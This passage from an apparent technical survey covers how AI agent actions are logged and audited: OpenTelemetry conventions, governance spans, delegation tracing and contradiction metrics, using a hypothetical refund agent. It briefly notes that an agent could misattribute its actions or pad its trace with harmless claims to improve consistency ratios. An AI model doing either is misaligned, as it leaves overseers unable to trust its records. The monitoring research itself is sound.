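The conventions are still changing. In June 2026 the project moved them to a separate repository so they could develop at their own pace. Wang reports that, as of 21 August 2026, the repository had no official release and still marked the conventions as "Development". OpenTelemetry's new repository already had 123 open issues in May. OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, the page at the old address, is now a short notice pointing to the new repository, and OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the old register of attribute names, marks the attributes as moved.

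Engineers who wrote software against older versions have had to follow several changes. Greptime lists these:

| Version | Change |
|---|---|
| 1.37 | New format for chat history; `gen_ai.provider.name` replaces `gen_ai.system` |
| 1.38 | Event for evaluation results; details of tool definitions and calls |
| 1.39 | Conventions for MCP |
| 1.40 | Span for retrieval; counts of cached tokens |
| 1.41 | Reasoning tokens; workflows; tool spans must include the tool's name |

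Under OpenTelemetry's guidance, instrumentation from version 1.36 or earlier should keep emitting the old attribute names unless an operator opts in to the new ones, so that existing dashboards don't break. An organization can therefore have both sets of names in its logs. If it switched in July, an auditor who searched the year's spans for `gen_ai.provider.name` equal to `anthropic` would find no calls before July and might conclude that the agent was not yet running.

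Changing a field's meaning without changing its name is more dangerous, because the search still returns results. If the shop switched its `amount` field from cents to dollars without a new version number, a program that still expected cents would read a $240 refund as $2.40 and find that P2 did not apply. Every entry should include the version number, and the shop should keep each old definition as long as it keeps entries that use it.

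Software can reconcile the versions. Honeycomb's *OpenTelemetry Collector Configuration for LLM Observability* (2026), from a monitoring vendor, describes a collector, a program between the agent and the store that converts differing schemas to one form and redacts sensitive content. This makes searching easier, but the converted entry is a derived copy, and a mistake in the conversion rules would affect every record that passed through. For audits, the shop should also keep the entry as it arrived, where privacy rules allow.

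OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents write the logging code for a framework. Engineers review the plan and the code, and a tool called Weaver checks the emitted data against the conventions. Checks against the conventions can catch a misnamed field, but they cannot establish that a field's value is correct.

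### Extensions for governance

Several proposals add policy decisions to OpenTelemetry's spans. *Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed one, a commercial platform from Algen.AI, where most of the paper's authors work. The platform gives each automatic check its own span, with a category and an enforcement mode (log only, warn or block). In the worked example, an assistant for loan applications declares itself high-risk when it starts. One check blocks attempts to manipulate the model before they reach it, and another replaces personal details with markers. Traccia then adds the model's identity, fingerprints of the input and output, and the risk class to the parent span. A reviewer's decision can refer to the run by its trace identifier.

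Traccia also looks for checks that never ran. When a run ends, it infers from the spans whether the agent called models or used tools, and lists the safeguards expected for such a run. The list helps distinguish a check that found nothing from one that did not exist, but it is based on Traccia's general rules, not the shop's policy.

Auditors should trust some of Traccia's labels more than others, because it detects some events from explicit check spans, some from a provider's own safety signals and some by matching keywords in error messages. Its detection layer assigns the label "block" after inspecting completed spans, so the label alone doesn't prove that anything was stopped, although in the loan example the check does stop the request. Reviewers in that example examine runs that have already happened, so a recorded approval would not satisfy P2 unless its recorded time was before the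 payment.

Traccia deletes raw execution traces on a schedule set by the customer's billing plan but keeps governance records in a separate database. A reviewer's approval could therefore outlive the run it refers to, leaving it with an identifier for a deleted trace. The paper illustrates the platform with one example and does not measure how often the links or labels are correct.

Pathak and Jain's *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry* (2026) also adds governance attributes to OpenTelemetry. According to Solozobov's *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026), they object that existing tools leave governance to later analysis and so detect violations only after the damage is done. They want to use the same data for enforcement as events happen.

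Solozobov's Decision Event Schema prescribes one record per decision, rather than per operation, with seven properties: the inputs, the policy basis, the operator's identity, the authorization envelope (the limits within which the agent was allowed to act), the reasoning trace, the output action and the state afterwards. For the refund shop, this schema is closer to the decision record than anything in the core conventions, because a record without a policy basis would be visibly incomplete.

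### Recording what came from what

A span tree shows that the order lookup ran before the model call. It does not show that the proposal relied on the date the lookup returned. PROV, a vocabulary that the web standards body W3C published in 2013, has terms for this. It distinguishes entities (things such as a document or a proposal), activities (things that happen) and agents (whoever or whatever bears responsibility, so the human reviewer counts as an "agent" here too). Three of its relations would describe the refund proposal:

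- the proposal *wasGeneratedBy* the model call;
- the proposal *wasDerivedFrom* the order record;
- the proposal *wasAttributedTo* the refund agent.

If the shop later found that its order system had been returning wrong delivery dates, it could follow the derivation links forward to every proposal that relied on those dates. A search by time would return every refund from the period, including those that never used a delivery date.

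The value of these links depends on how the software creates them. Solozobov's Decision Trace Reconstructor, a tool that rebuilds decisions from exported logs, produces a PROV graph of this kind. It sorts the log fragments by time and uses a heuristic to connect each tool call to the earlier prompt or plan that led to it. These links are reasonable leads, but they are inferred afterwards. In the refund case, such a tool might well link the claim that the request was in time (c2) to the order record because the record was in the model's context, even if the model never compared the dates. The audit record should show whether the running system observed a derivation or a later program inferred it.

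### Carrying authority from one agent to another

Suppose the refund agent passes approved refunds to a payments agent that another team runs on its own servers. If the message includes the trace identifier, the payment joins the same execution trace. If a queue drops the identifier, the payments agent starts a new trace, and its log contains a valid payment with no visible origin.

Restoring the trace identifier would not fully solve this. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, argue that traces link events by cause and effect, but accountability depends on the authority under which an agent acted, and the two don't always match. They define a delegation as a lasting grant of authority from a person or service to an agent. One delegation can cover several unconnected traces, for example when an agent retries a failed step the next day.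 A single trace can also include work done under several delegations, as when a payments agent settles a batch of refunds for different customers.

Each identifier therefore answers a different question:

| Identifier dropped | What the auditor loses |
|---|---|
| Tool call | Which of several proposals the reviewer refused |
| Trace and parent span | Which operation led to which |
| Delegation | Which grant of authority covered the payment |
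| Parent delegation | That the payments agent was working for the refund agent |
| Principal | Which person or service granted the authority |
| Agent instance | Which of several running copies acted |

Mishra and Sharad, who work at Splunk, a log-analysis company owned by Cisco, prove that ordinary logs cannot in general supply a missing delegation. They treat logging as a function that takes in everything about a run and keeps only part of it:

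F(E, R_causal, attr, D, R_auth) = (E, R_causal, attr)

Here E is the set of events, R_causal the causal links between them, attr their attributes, D the set of delegations, and R_auth the assignment of events to delegations. D and R_auth do not appear on the right-hand side, so any two assignments produce the same log, as in Zhao's proof about the missing approval field.

The short example given with the proof fails as printed. It compares assigning six events in two traces by trace with assigning them by tool, but the two assignments are identical because the first trace contains all the Google Drive events and no others. The proof still holds because it requires only two different assignments, and six events can be divided between two delegations in 62 ways when each gets at least one.

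The proof applies only if no attribute reveals the delegation. In the refund shop, the order number would often reveal it, because each request concerns one order. Delegation is harder to trace for agents that read shared documents or post in shared channels, where nothing in an event identifies a particular request.

Mishra and Sharad propose recording the delegation when the agent acts. A gateway between the agents and their tools issues each delegation identifier, ties it to an authenticated person or service, and attaches it to every call. If an agent creates a sub-agent, the sub-agent either inherits the identifier or receives a new one that names its parent, so an auditor can retrieve a delegation and all its descendants. When the context is missing, the gateway writes "unbound" or "unknown" instead of leaving a blank. The gateway treats anything the agent reports about itself as a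 hint, since a faulty agent could otherwise attribute its actions to someone else's request. OpenTelemetry can pass an identifier between services through its baggage feature, but does not define who may issue one or what its absence means.

The minimal event has seven required fields: the time, an event identifier, the delegation, the principal, the agent, the tool and a standard verb such as read, write, share or invoke. The parent delegation is optional, which is safe only if sub-agents inherit their identifier. The outcome is optional too, so a minimal entry does not show whether a payment succeeded. The event has no field for an amount because the design deliberately leaves out the content of calls. An auditor could use these events to establish on whose authority the payments agent acted, but would still need the decision record to check P2.

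The design also helps detect some deliberate evasion. An employee could avoid P2 by splitting a $240 refund into two of $120 under separate delegations. Each refund would comply on its own, but both records would list the same principal, so a search by principal would return both. However, the gateway does not record actions that bypass it.

### How well ordinary logs recover a delegation

Mishra and Sharad simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents to find out how much auditors lose without delegation identifiers. They tried to regroup the events by delegation using three methods: by trace, by time window, and by a hybrid of trace, time, user, agent and tool that approximates current practice in security teams. Recall is the share of a delegation's events that a method puts in the right group. The figures in brackets are 5th percentiles, which show how each method does on its hardest cases.

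| Simulated work | Unconnected pieces per delegation (median) | Recall by trace | Recall by time window | Recall by hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel reads across tools | 35 | 0.06 (0.03) | 1 (0.79) | 1 (1) |
| Several cooperating agents | 1 | 1 (0.50) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| Retries and backtracking | 55 | 0.04 (0.03) | 1 (0.68) | 1 (1) |

When one delegation breaks into 35 unconnected pieces, an investigator who follows a single trace will find about 6% of what the agent did. Organizations whose agents retry often should not treat a single trace as a complete record.

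A method can reach perfect recall by putting too many events in each group, so the hybrid's perfect recall does not show that its groups are accurate. The paper does not report what share of the grouped events belonged in their groups. It instead reports ambiguity, which is the number of different groupings that fit the log. The hybrid's median ambiguity was 1,543 for parallel reads and 107,718 for cooperating agents. Low ambiguity does not guarantee accurate groups either. For parallel reads, grouping by trace had a median ambiguity of 1 but missed 94% of the events.

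The paper's results table gives the time window an ambiguity of 10,856 and a weak recall of 0.79, but the discussion attributes the first figure to the trace method and the second to the hybrid. The simulation of cooperating agents also produced one connected trace per delegation, so it did not test the fragmentation it was meant to create.

The proposed gateway scores perfectly on both measures by construction, because it supplies the true assignments for the experiment. The claim also covers only calls that pass through the gateway, a share set at 80% in the simulation. The overhead, by contrast, was measured in a small deployment with about 70,000 events. Each event grew from 341 to 588 bytes, and the gateway added less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls. By the researchers' count, a typical investigation needed one to three search operations instead of six to fourteen.

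### Six vendor formats compared

Solozobov applied the Decision Event Schema to one example log from each of six sources: Amazon's Bedrock Agents, LangSmith (a monitoring product from LangChain), Anthropic's tool use, OpenAI's agent software, OpenTelemetry data of the kind Google's Vertex Agent Engine exports, and MCP. The Decision Trace Reconstructor then classified each of the seven properties as fully recoverable, partly recoverable, absent, or opaque, meaning the information exists but outsiders cannot inspect it.

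| Property | In the refund case | Full | Partial | Absent | Opaque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Order, dates, amount | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy basis | Refund policy, version 7 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Operator identity | Account behind the run | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Authorization envelope | What the agent was allowed to pay | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reasoning trace | Text behind the proposal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
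| Output action | Proposed payment of $240 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| State afterwards | No transfer made | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

All six logs preserved the agent's action, but none preserved its reasoning in readable form. The logs differed most on the policy, which was fully recoverable for Bedrock, LangSmith and OpenAI but absent for the other three. An auditor with a log that lacked the policy could tell what the agent did but not which rule applied to it.

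The completeness score is a point total divided by seven, with one point for each full property and half a point for each partial one. Bedrock and OpenAI scored 6/7 (85.7%), LangSmith and Anthropic 5/7 (71.4%), and OpenTelemetry and MCP 3/7 (42.9%). OpenTelemetry had three full properties but lacked the policy, the authorization and the final state, while MCP had two full properties and two partial ones. Solozobov calls the score strict, but it includes partial credit. If only full properties counted, MCP would fall to 28.6%.

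These percentages should not guide a purchase, because each comes from a single hand-made example of at most 50 fragments, written to demonstrate the tool, with placeholder times and identifiers. The policy was recoverable for Bedrock because the example includes a step that names "refund-policy-v3". Without that step, the same format would have scored zero on that property. A production log could score higher if the operator adds fields, or lower if someone redacts them.

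Solozobov worked alone, with his own schema and tool, so no second person checked whether the categories were sensible. He acknowledges this, declines to rank the vendors and plans a larger study with two annotators and 20 to 50 real logs per source. The uniform result for reasoning may also be partly due to the method, which classifies model reasoning as opaque for all six sources.

The formats have also changed since the May 2026 comparison. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic added an OpenTelemetry export in October, as a public beta. The version Solozobov examined had no separate execution trace, so an investigator had to reconstruct tool calls from the message history.

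The method is more useful than the scores because a shop can apply it to its own logs in an afternoon. It could export the records of three refunds, one that the reviewer refused, one that went through and one that the agent retried after a block, and have two people independently check each for the seven properties. If they found no policy version or could not match an approval to a payment, the shop would know which field to add before the next run.

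## Defining and calculating contradiction metrics

Once log entries share field names and identifiers, a program can compare their statements and flag conflicts. A contradiction is a set of claims that cannot all be true together, given the stated premises. Contradiction metrics quantify these conflicts. A governor could use them to decide whether to hold a payment, and an auditor could use them to choose which of a thousand runs to read first. There is no standard metric. The candidates come from language processing and formal logic, and their results for the refund agent's six claims range from a perfect score to a count of three separate conflicts.

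### What can conflict with what

| Kind of conflict | Example from the refund shop |
|---|---|
| Claims within one reasoning trace | The agent states that approval is needed (c4), then that it is not (c6) |
| Reasoning and answer | The reasoning puts the request at day 35, but the reply tells the customer it was in time |
| Reasoning and action | The reasoning states that approval is needed, but the agent pays without it |
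| Claim and tool result | The agent gives the delivery date as 10 March, but the order system returned 1 March |
| Claim and policy | The agent states that a $240 refund needs no approval, which P2 rules out |
| Two governor decisions on like cases | The governor escalates one $240 refund and allows an identical one |
| Positions across sessions | The agent tells a customer in May that opened goods can be returned, and in June that they can't |

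Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELDA*, sorted 36 kinds of agent failure from 55 studies by the part of the system where they arise. They place contradictory reasoning in the planning phase, conflicts between agents in the execution phase, and knowledge conflicts in both. They also list conflicting goals, such as a request for a ticket that is both cheap and fast. That conflict comes from the user's request, so it would be wrong to count it against the agent in a contradiction score.

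An action is neither true nor false, so it has to be restated as a claim before a program can compare it with other claims. The log can supply such a claim, for example "the agent paid $240 with no approval on file". That claim and "approval is needed" can both be true, as they are whenever someone breaks a rule. They conflict only if we also assume that the agent does what its own reasoning says is required. Even with that assumption, the refund case shows no clear conflict with c4, because the agent sent its proposal to a governor that could ask for the approval.

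Two governor decisions conflict only if the cases match on every field the policy uses, including the policy version. When the shop replays a model-based governor's decision, it can also score how far the answers agree. Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, use this calculation for K answers to the same question:

agreement = agreeing pairs of answers ÷ (K(K − 1)/2)

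If the governor escalates the $240 refund nine times out of ten and allows it once, 36 of the 45 pairs of decisions agree, or 80%. A governor that wrongly allowed it all ten times would score 100%, so the figure measures repeatability, not correctness.

The rules may also conflict with each other. Suppose the shop adds a rule that refunds to long-standing customers never need approval. The new rule is compatible with P2 until a long-standing customer asks for a $240 refund. *Measuring Inconsistency over Sequences of Business Rule Cases* (2021) presents a tool for such situations, which takes a shared set of rules and a sequence of cases and calculates which rules are most problematic across the sequence. The shop could run its April refunds through such a tool to find the rule that most needs rewriting.

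### Revisions, doubts, changed facts and suppositions

Some statements look contradictory and are not. A program that compares bare sentences may flag all of these:

- **Revision.** "The request is in time. No, that is 35 days, so it is late." The agent has explicitly withdrawn the earlier claim.
- **Uncertainty.** "Approval may be needed" and "approval may not be needed" can both be true.
- **Changed facts.** "No payment has gone out" can be true at 14:02 and false at 14:40.
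- **Hypothetical reasoning.** "If the amount were $150, no approval would be needed" makes no claim about the $240 refund.

Zhou and colleagues describe a contradiction as a reversal without new information. This is a useful test for an unacknowledged change of position, but it would wrongly count the revision above as a contradiction, because the agent only recounts the days. An explicit withdrawal should resolve the conflict whether or not new evidence prompted it. The log should keep both the withdrawn claim and the withdrawal, because an auditor may want to know that the agent had claimed the request was in time.

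Across sessions, it is hard to tell a justified change of position from drift. For *BeliefShift*, Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026) built 2,400 simulated histories in which a user's opinions change over 10 to 50 sessions. Some changes follow new evidence. Other sessions introduce nothing new and test whether the model nudges the user towards a different view. The metrics measure how well an agent tracks the user's positions rather than whether its own are consistent, but a team could adapt two of them.

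The evidence sensitivity index is the share of sessions with new evidence in which the tracked position changed, minus the same share for sessions without new evidence. Suppose the refund agent changes its advice in 18 of 20 sessions that follow a policy change, and in 6 of 40 sessions where nothing relevant has changed. Its index is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. An agent that changed its advice at the same rate in both situations would score zero.

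The contradiction resolution rate covers sessions in which the user contradicts an earlier position:

resolution rate = contradictions the agent acknowledges and tries to reconcile ÷ contradictory sessions

The formula counts each session as either resolved or unresolved, but the instructions to human raters allow partial credit for an implicit acknowledgment. Anyone who uses the rate should state whether they allow partial credit.

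A third metric, the drift coherence score, needs correction before use. It compares the direction of the agent's change with the direction of the user's true change, in sessions where the user's position should not have changed. If the true change is exactly zero, the published formula gives a perfect score of 1 no matter how far the agent drifted.

### Turning text into claims

All the metrics depend on what counts as one claim. An extractor should split "the request is late and needs approval" into two claims, replace "it" with the order number when "it" refers to an order, and merge two wordings of the same statement. Language models usually do the extraction. In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026), the model that answers a question also converts its answer into a logical statement. The extractor records the statement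 as true if the model judges that the case file proves it, and as false if the model judges that the file rules it out. An answer of "unknown" produces no claim.

Two annotators checked a sample of these extractions and accepted 91% to 95% of them, depending on the subject area. Even at that accuracy, many traces will contain an error. If an extractor gets each claim right 93% of the time, independently, it will get all six refund claims right in about 65% of runs (0.93⁶).

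When extraction fails, Salla and colleagues' system falls back to "unknown", which drops the claim. Dropping a claim can remove a contradiction but never create one, so the fallback mostly adds false findings of consistency, though Salla and colleagues describe it as preventing them. If the extractor failed on c6, for example, the conflict over approval in the refund case would go undetected.

Each claim also needs a time and a scope. The time is the moment the claim is about, which may differ from when the agent wrote it. The scope includes which order the claim is about and whether the agent asserted the claim, considered it or later withdrew it. In the refund case, c4 and c6 conflict because both concern order 5512 at the moment of payment. They would not conflict if c6 were about the customer's earlier $80 order.

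How long a conflict lasts may also matter. Corea, Grant and Thimm (2022), in *Measuring Inconsistency in Declarative Process Specifications*, compare two pairs of rules for a business process. One pair requires something to be both true and false at the next step, and the other requires this at every later step. Six standard measures from propositional logic give both pairs the same score because none takes time into account. Corea and colleagues argue that a measure for processes should rate the lasting conflict as worse. For the shop, such a measure would rate two rules that disagree throughout a refund as worse than two that disagree about one moment in it.

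The next choice is which statements the test takes as given, called its premises. The conflict between c3 (the amount is $240) and c6 (no approval is needed) exists only if P2 is a premise. Parisi and Grant (2019), in *Inconsistency Measures for Relational Databases*, distinguish two ways of handling such rules. The first allows that either the rule or the data could be wrong. The second assumes the rule is correct, so only the data can be wrong. An audit of the agent needs the second approach, since otherwise a program could "repair" the conflict by deleting P2. An audit of the policy might need the first.

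### Scores from language inference

The cheapest automatic test is natural language inference. A classifier reads two passages and estimates whether the second follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Şenol and colleagues apply it to each sentence of a reasoning trace and the one after it. For a trace of n sentences,

local coherence = 1 − (contradictory consecutive pairs ÷ (n − 1))

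The score for a set of traces is the average of their individual scores. The refund trace has six claims and so five consecutive pairs, none of which is contradictory. Even a perfect classifier would therefore give the trace a coherence of 1, the best possible score, because an unrelated remark about the request date separates the agent's two conflicting statements on approval.

Some rules in the calculation also favour a high score. A one-sentence response automatically scores 1. If a batch of tests fails for technical reasons, the program labels the affected pairs neutral, so a software fault looks the same as an absence of contradictions. Şenol and colleagues caution that a high score means only that the test detected no local contradiction.

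The obvious extension is to test every pair of claims, however far apart:

all-pairs rate = contradictory pairs ÷ (n(n − 1)/2)

Six claims make 15 pairs. With no policy among the premises, only c4 and c6 conflict, so the rate is 1 of 15, or 6.7%. With P2 as a premise, c3 and c6 conflict as well, which raises the rate to 2 of 15, or 13.3%. The number of checks grows quickly, since a trace with 100 claims has 4,950 pairs.

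A perfect test of all 15 pairs still misses the late request. The conflict lies among c1 (delivery on 1 March), c2 (the request is within 30 days) and c5 (the request came on 5 April), and any two of these can be true together:

- c1 and c2 are both true if the request came on 10 March.
- c2 and c5 are both true if delivery was on 20 March.
- c1 and c5 are both true if the request was late.

The three claims are inconsistent only when taken together. A better classifier would not help, because it would correctly find no contradiction in any pair. Testing every group of three would find this conflict, but 100 claims make 161,700 such groups, and other conflicts may involve four or more claims.

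Another option is to compare each new statement with everything before it. Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *D-SMART*, do this for conversations. Their consistency score for turn i is

CSᵢ = ((P(entailment) − P(contradiction)) + 1) ÷ 2

where the probabilities come from a classifier that compares the turn with the dialogue history. Full entailment gives 1, full contradiction gives 0 and a neutral statement gives 0.5. They also report the share of turns that the classifier labels as entailed.

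On the refund claims, a perfect version of this test would find the date conflict, because c1 and c2 are both in the history when c5 arrives. Claim c1 has no history, so the mean excludes it. Without the policy, c2, c3 and c4 each score 0.5 and c5 and c6 each score 0, which gives a mean of 0.3. If the history also contains P2, c4 follows from P2 and the amount, so c4 scores 1 and the mean rises to 0.4.

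These means are hard to interpret. A flawless trace of only new facts would score 0.5, and so would a trace in which half the statements were entailed and half were contradictions. Repeating what is already established raises the score, which may suit a chatbot that should stick to its earlier answers, but an agent gathering evidence has to add facts that don't follow from earlier ones. For auditing, the shop should therefore keep the probability of contradiction for each claim as well as the combined score.

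### A judge model's count of unresolved contradictions

A general language model can act as the judge instead of a specialised classifier. Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *AbductionBench*, use one model to cut a reasoning trace into steps and then have a judge examine them. One of its tasks is to count unresolved contradictions, defined as steps whose claim the trace later contradicts without acknowledging or resolving the conflict. The rate is

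unresolved rate = steps with an unresolved contradiction ÷ all steps

The judge returns only counts and a list with one entry per step, and ordinary code calculates the rate. The program rejects any list whose length does not match the number of steps. Salimi and colleagues count backtracking steps separately from uncertainty markers. In a backtracking step, the model identifies an error or contradiction in its earlier reasoning and changes direction. Uncertainty markers are hedges and expressions of doubt. This separation suits an audit because an agent that catches its own mistakes gets a different score from one that leaves them uncorrected.

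For the refund trace, the most natural reading gives 2 of 6, because the trace later contradicts c2 (through the dates) and c4 (through c6). A stricter judge could reach 4 of 6 by also counting c3, since P2 and c6 together conflict with a $240 amount, and even c1, since c2 and c5 together conflict with a delivery on 1 March. The definition does not specify which members of a three-way conflict count as contradicted, so the judge's instructions need to specify this.

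The definition also marks the earlier of two contradictory statements, even if the later one is wrong. In the dispute over approval, it marks c4, which is true, and leaves the false c6 unmarked because nothing comes after it. The rate measures how much of the trace the agent later contradicted, so the marked statements should not be read as a list of false claims.

### Testing all the claims together

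A solver is a program that takes logical and arithmetical statements and determines whether any combination of values makes them all true. If one exists, the statements are satisfiable. For the refund case, the shop could write the delivery date as d, the request date as r, the amount as a, and "approval is needed" as A:

| Statement | Logical form |
|---|---|
| c1 | d = 1 March |
| c2 | r − d ≤ 30 days |
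| c3 | a = $240 |
| c4 | A |
| c5 | r = 5 April |
| c6 | not A |
| P2, as a premise | if a > $200, then A |

P1 defines "the 30 days" in c2, and the solver calculates the dates. Given c1 and c5, c2 becomes 35 ≤ 30, which no assignment can satisfy.

Salla and colleagues designed their metrics for a series of related questions about one set of facts and rules. A reasoning trace can use the same metrics if each new claim takes the place of an answer. After t claims, the statements to test are

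Bₜ = premises and c1 and … and cₜ

The solver tests Bₜ after every claim, which gives four metrics for a trace of n claims:

- **Final satisfiability** is whether Bₙ, the complete set, is satisfiable. Over many runs, it becomes the share of runs that end in a consistent state.
- **Prefix consistency** is the number of steps at which Bₜ is satisfiable, divided by n.
- **Contradiction density** is the number of steps at which Bₜ₋₁ was satisfiable and Bₜ is not, divided by n.
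- **Revision cost** is the number of claims that must change to make the set satisfiable again.

The refund claims and the policy are jointly satisfiable after each of the first four steps. Step 5 adds the request date, which makes them unsatisfiable, and they remain so at step 6. The complete set therefore fails the consistency check. Prefix consistency is 4 of 6 (67%), and contradiction density is 1 of 6 (17%).

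The density misses the conflict over approval because it counts only changes from satisfiable to unsatisfiable, and the dates have already made the claims unsatisfiable when c6 arrives at step 6. The same limit applies to any trace in which the agent withdraws nothing. Adding statements can never make an unsatisfiable set satisfiable, so such a trace has at most one of these changes, however many conflicts it contains, and its density is either zero or 1/n. A trace of 60 claims with 50 conflicts would score 1/60, which is better than the refund trace's score.

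The program should check that the premises are consistent before it checks the first claim. If two of the shop's rules conflict, B₀ is already unsatisfiable, and so is every later set. Prefix consistency and contradiction density are then both zero, but zero is a perfect score for density. A program that reported only density would therefore give every refund a perfect score even though the policy contradicts itself.

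When a set fails the consistency check, many solvers can return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of its statements that conflict on their own. At step 5 the core could be c1, c2 and c5, which shows the auditor where to look. At step 6 the solver may return the same three claims and omit the conflict over approval, so one core is not a complete list of conflicts.

Salla and colleagues also use the core to guide repairs. Their system prefers to change the newest claim before retracting older ones, and it accepts any change that makes the set satisfiable. In the refund case, the newest claim at step 5 is the request date, which is true. Changing it to "unknown" would make the record consistent but less accurate, because it would remove a true claim and keep c2, the false claim that the request was in time. An auditor can use the system to locate a conflict, but needs the order record to decide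 which claim to give up.

### Minimal conflicts and the smallest repair

Parisi and Grant trace the idea of measuring inconsistency in logic back more than forty years, and date systematic work on it to the early 2000s. Researchers including Anthony Hunter, Sébastien Konieczny, John Grant and Matthias Thimm have since developed a family of measures, most of which start from minimal inconsistent sets. A set of claims is minimal inconsistent if it is inconsistent but removing any one claim makes it consistent.

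With the policy as premises, the refund trace has three minimal inconsistent sets:

- {c1, c2, c5}, because 35 days exceeds 30;
- {c3, c6}, because P2 requires approval for $240;
- {c4, c6}, because approval cannot be both needed and not needed.

All six claims together are inconsistent too, but they don't form a minimal set, because the conflict remains if one drops c3. Several measures follow from the list:

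| Measure | Calculation | Refund trace |
|---|---|---|
| Drastic measure | 1 if the set is inconsistent, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Number of minimal sets | Count of the list | 3 |
| Weighted number | Sum of 1 ÷ size over the minimal sets | 1/3 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.33 |
| Problematic claims | Claims that appear in at least one minimal set | 6 |
| Repair size | Fewest claims whose removal restores consistency | 2 |

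The smallest repair removes two claims. Removing c6 resolves both conflicts over approval, and removing any one of c1, c2 and c5 resolves the date conflict. No single removal is enough, because the date conflict shares no claim with the other two. Repair size is similar to Salla and colleagues' revision cost, except that repair size is a true minimum. Their system gives a language model only a few attempts to find a repair, so its revision cost may be higher than the minimum.

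The weighted count is based on an intuition, reported by Parisi and Grant, that a conflict is milder when it takes more statements to produce. *Measuring Inconsistency in Argument Graphs* (2017) also uses both the plain and weighted counts. The intuition seems doubtful for auditing, because the three-claim conflict over dates gets the lowest weight even though it reveals a breach of P1 and is the hardest of the three conflicts for a reader to notice.

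Corea and colleagues list four properties that researchers have said such measures should have. These properties help show what the language-based scores lack.

**Consistency** requires a measure to be zero exactly when the claims are consistent. The all-pairs rate fails this requirement because it returns 0 of 3 on c1, c2 and c5 alone, which are inconsistent together even though no two of them contradict each other.

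**Monotony** means adding claims never lowers the value, and **free-formula independence** means removing a claim that belongs to no minimal set leaves the value unchanged. Suppose the agent adds a seventh claim, that the customer paid by card. The number of minimal sets stays at 3 and the repair size at 2. But the all-pairs rate falls from 2 of 15 to 2 of 21 and the contradiction density from 1 of 6 to 1 of 7, so any agent could improve its ratios by adding harmless remarks.

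**Dominance** means that replacing a consistent claim with a weaker one never raises the value. If the agent had written "the amount is over $100" instead of "$240", P2 would no longer determine whether approval was needed. {c3, c6} would then no longer be contradictory, leaving two minimal sets.

Parisi and Grant point out that ratios shouldn't be required to satisfy monotony, because they are meant to fall when consistent information dilutes the conflict. Ratios are useful for comparing traces of different lengths, since a trace with 600 claims will probably contain more conflicts than one with six. But a governor deciding whether to hold one payment needs the count, because a conflict over approval is no less serious in a long trace. The shop should store both the counts and the denominators so that anyone can calculate the ratios.

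Averaging across runs requires a similar choice. If one trace has a single pair of claims, which conflict, and another has 20 consecutive pairs with no conflict, the average of their rates is 50%. Pooling the pairs gives 1 of 21, or about 5%. Şenol and colleagues average the rates, which gives short traces the same weight as long ones.

Counts can be misleading because they depend on how the extractor divides the text. If the agent restates c6 as "no sign-off is required" and the extractor fails to merge the two claims, the refund trace has five minimal sets instead of three and its repair size rises from 2 to 3, even though the agent's errors and the danger to the shop have not changed.

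The interpretation of a single phrase can matter as much. The calculation above takes c6, "the refund can be paid without approval", to mean only that no approval is needed. It could also mean that the shop's rules permit the payment. In that case, c6 would also conflict with c1 and c5, since P1 forbids a refund on day 35. The number of minimal sets would rise to four, but the repair size would stay at 2. Repair size is often the more stable count because one wrong claim can take part in many conflicts.

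### The refund case with one claim withdrawn

Suppose the agent notices its mistake. At step 5 it writes that the request came on 5 April and so was not in time, which withdraws c2. It then goes on to c6 as before.

| Step | New claim | Satisfiable if nothing is withdrawn? | Satisfiable if c2 is withdrawn at step 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c1 | yes | yes |
| 2 | c2 | yes | yes |
| 3 | c3 | yes | yes |
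| 4 | c4 | yes | yes |
| 5 | c5 | no | yes |
| 6 | c6 | no | no |

The metrics respond very differently to the correction:

| Metric, with the policy as premises | Nothing withdrawn | c2 withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| All-pairs rate | 2 of 15 | 2 of 10 |
| Judge's unresolved steps | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Final satisfiability | no | no |
| Prefix consistency | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Contradiction density | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
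| Minimal inconsistent sets | 3 | 2 |
| Repair size | 2 | 1 |

Prefix consistency, the judge's count and both logical counts improve, as they should. The density stays the same because the conflict over approval now causes the one change counted. The all-pairs rate worsens from 13% to 20%. No test of the pairs had found the date conflict, so the withdrawal removes no contradictory pair and only shrinks the denominator. Keeping withdrawn claims in the denominator would hold the rate at 2 of 15.

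Correcting a mistake can even raise the density. If the agent states the request date at step 5, withdraws c2 in a separate step 6 and makes claim c6 at step 7, the claims become unsatisfiable, then satisfiable, then unsatisfiable again. They become unsatisfiable twice in 7 steps, a density of 29%, compared with 17% for the agent that never noticed its mistake. A limit on contradiction density would therefore favour agents that don't correct their errors.

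A test that compares sentences without tracking withdrawals has a similar fault. If an agent writes "the request is in time" and then corrects itself with "the request is late after all", the test counts the pair as a contradiction and local coherence falls. To prevent this, the extractor has to recognise the withdrawal before the test runs.

Treating every later claim as withdrawing the earlier ones would be just as wrong. D-SMART stores its memory of the conversation as a network of facts. When a new fact conflicts with old ones, a language model identifies the old ones and the system deletes them. This is sensible when a user corrects an address. In the refund case, however, the system would delete c4 when c6 arrived, leaving a false statement about approval and nothing in memory to contradict it. A shop that uses such a memory should log every deletion and the claim that caused it.

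### How the choice of premises changes the result

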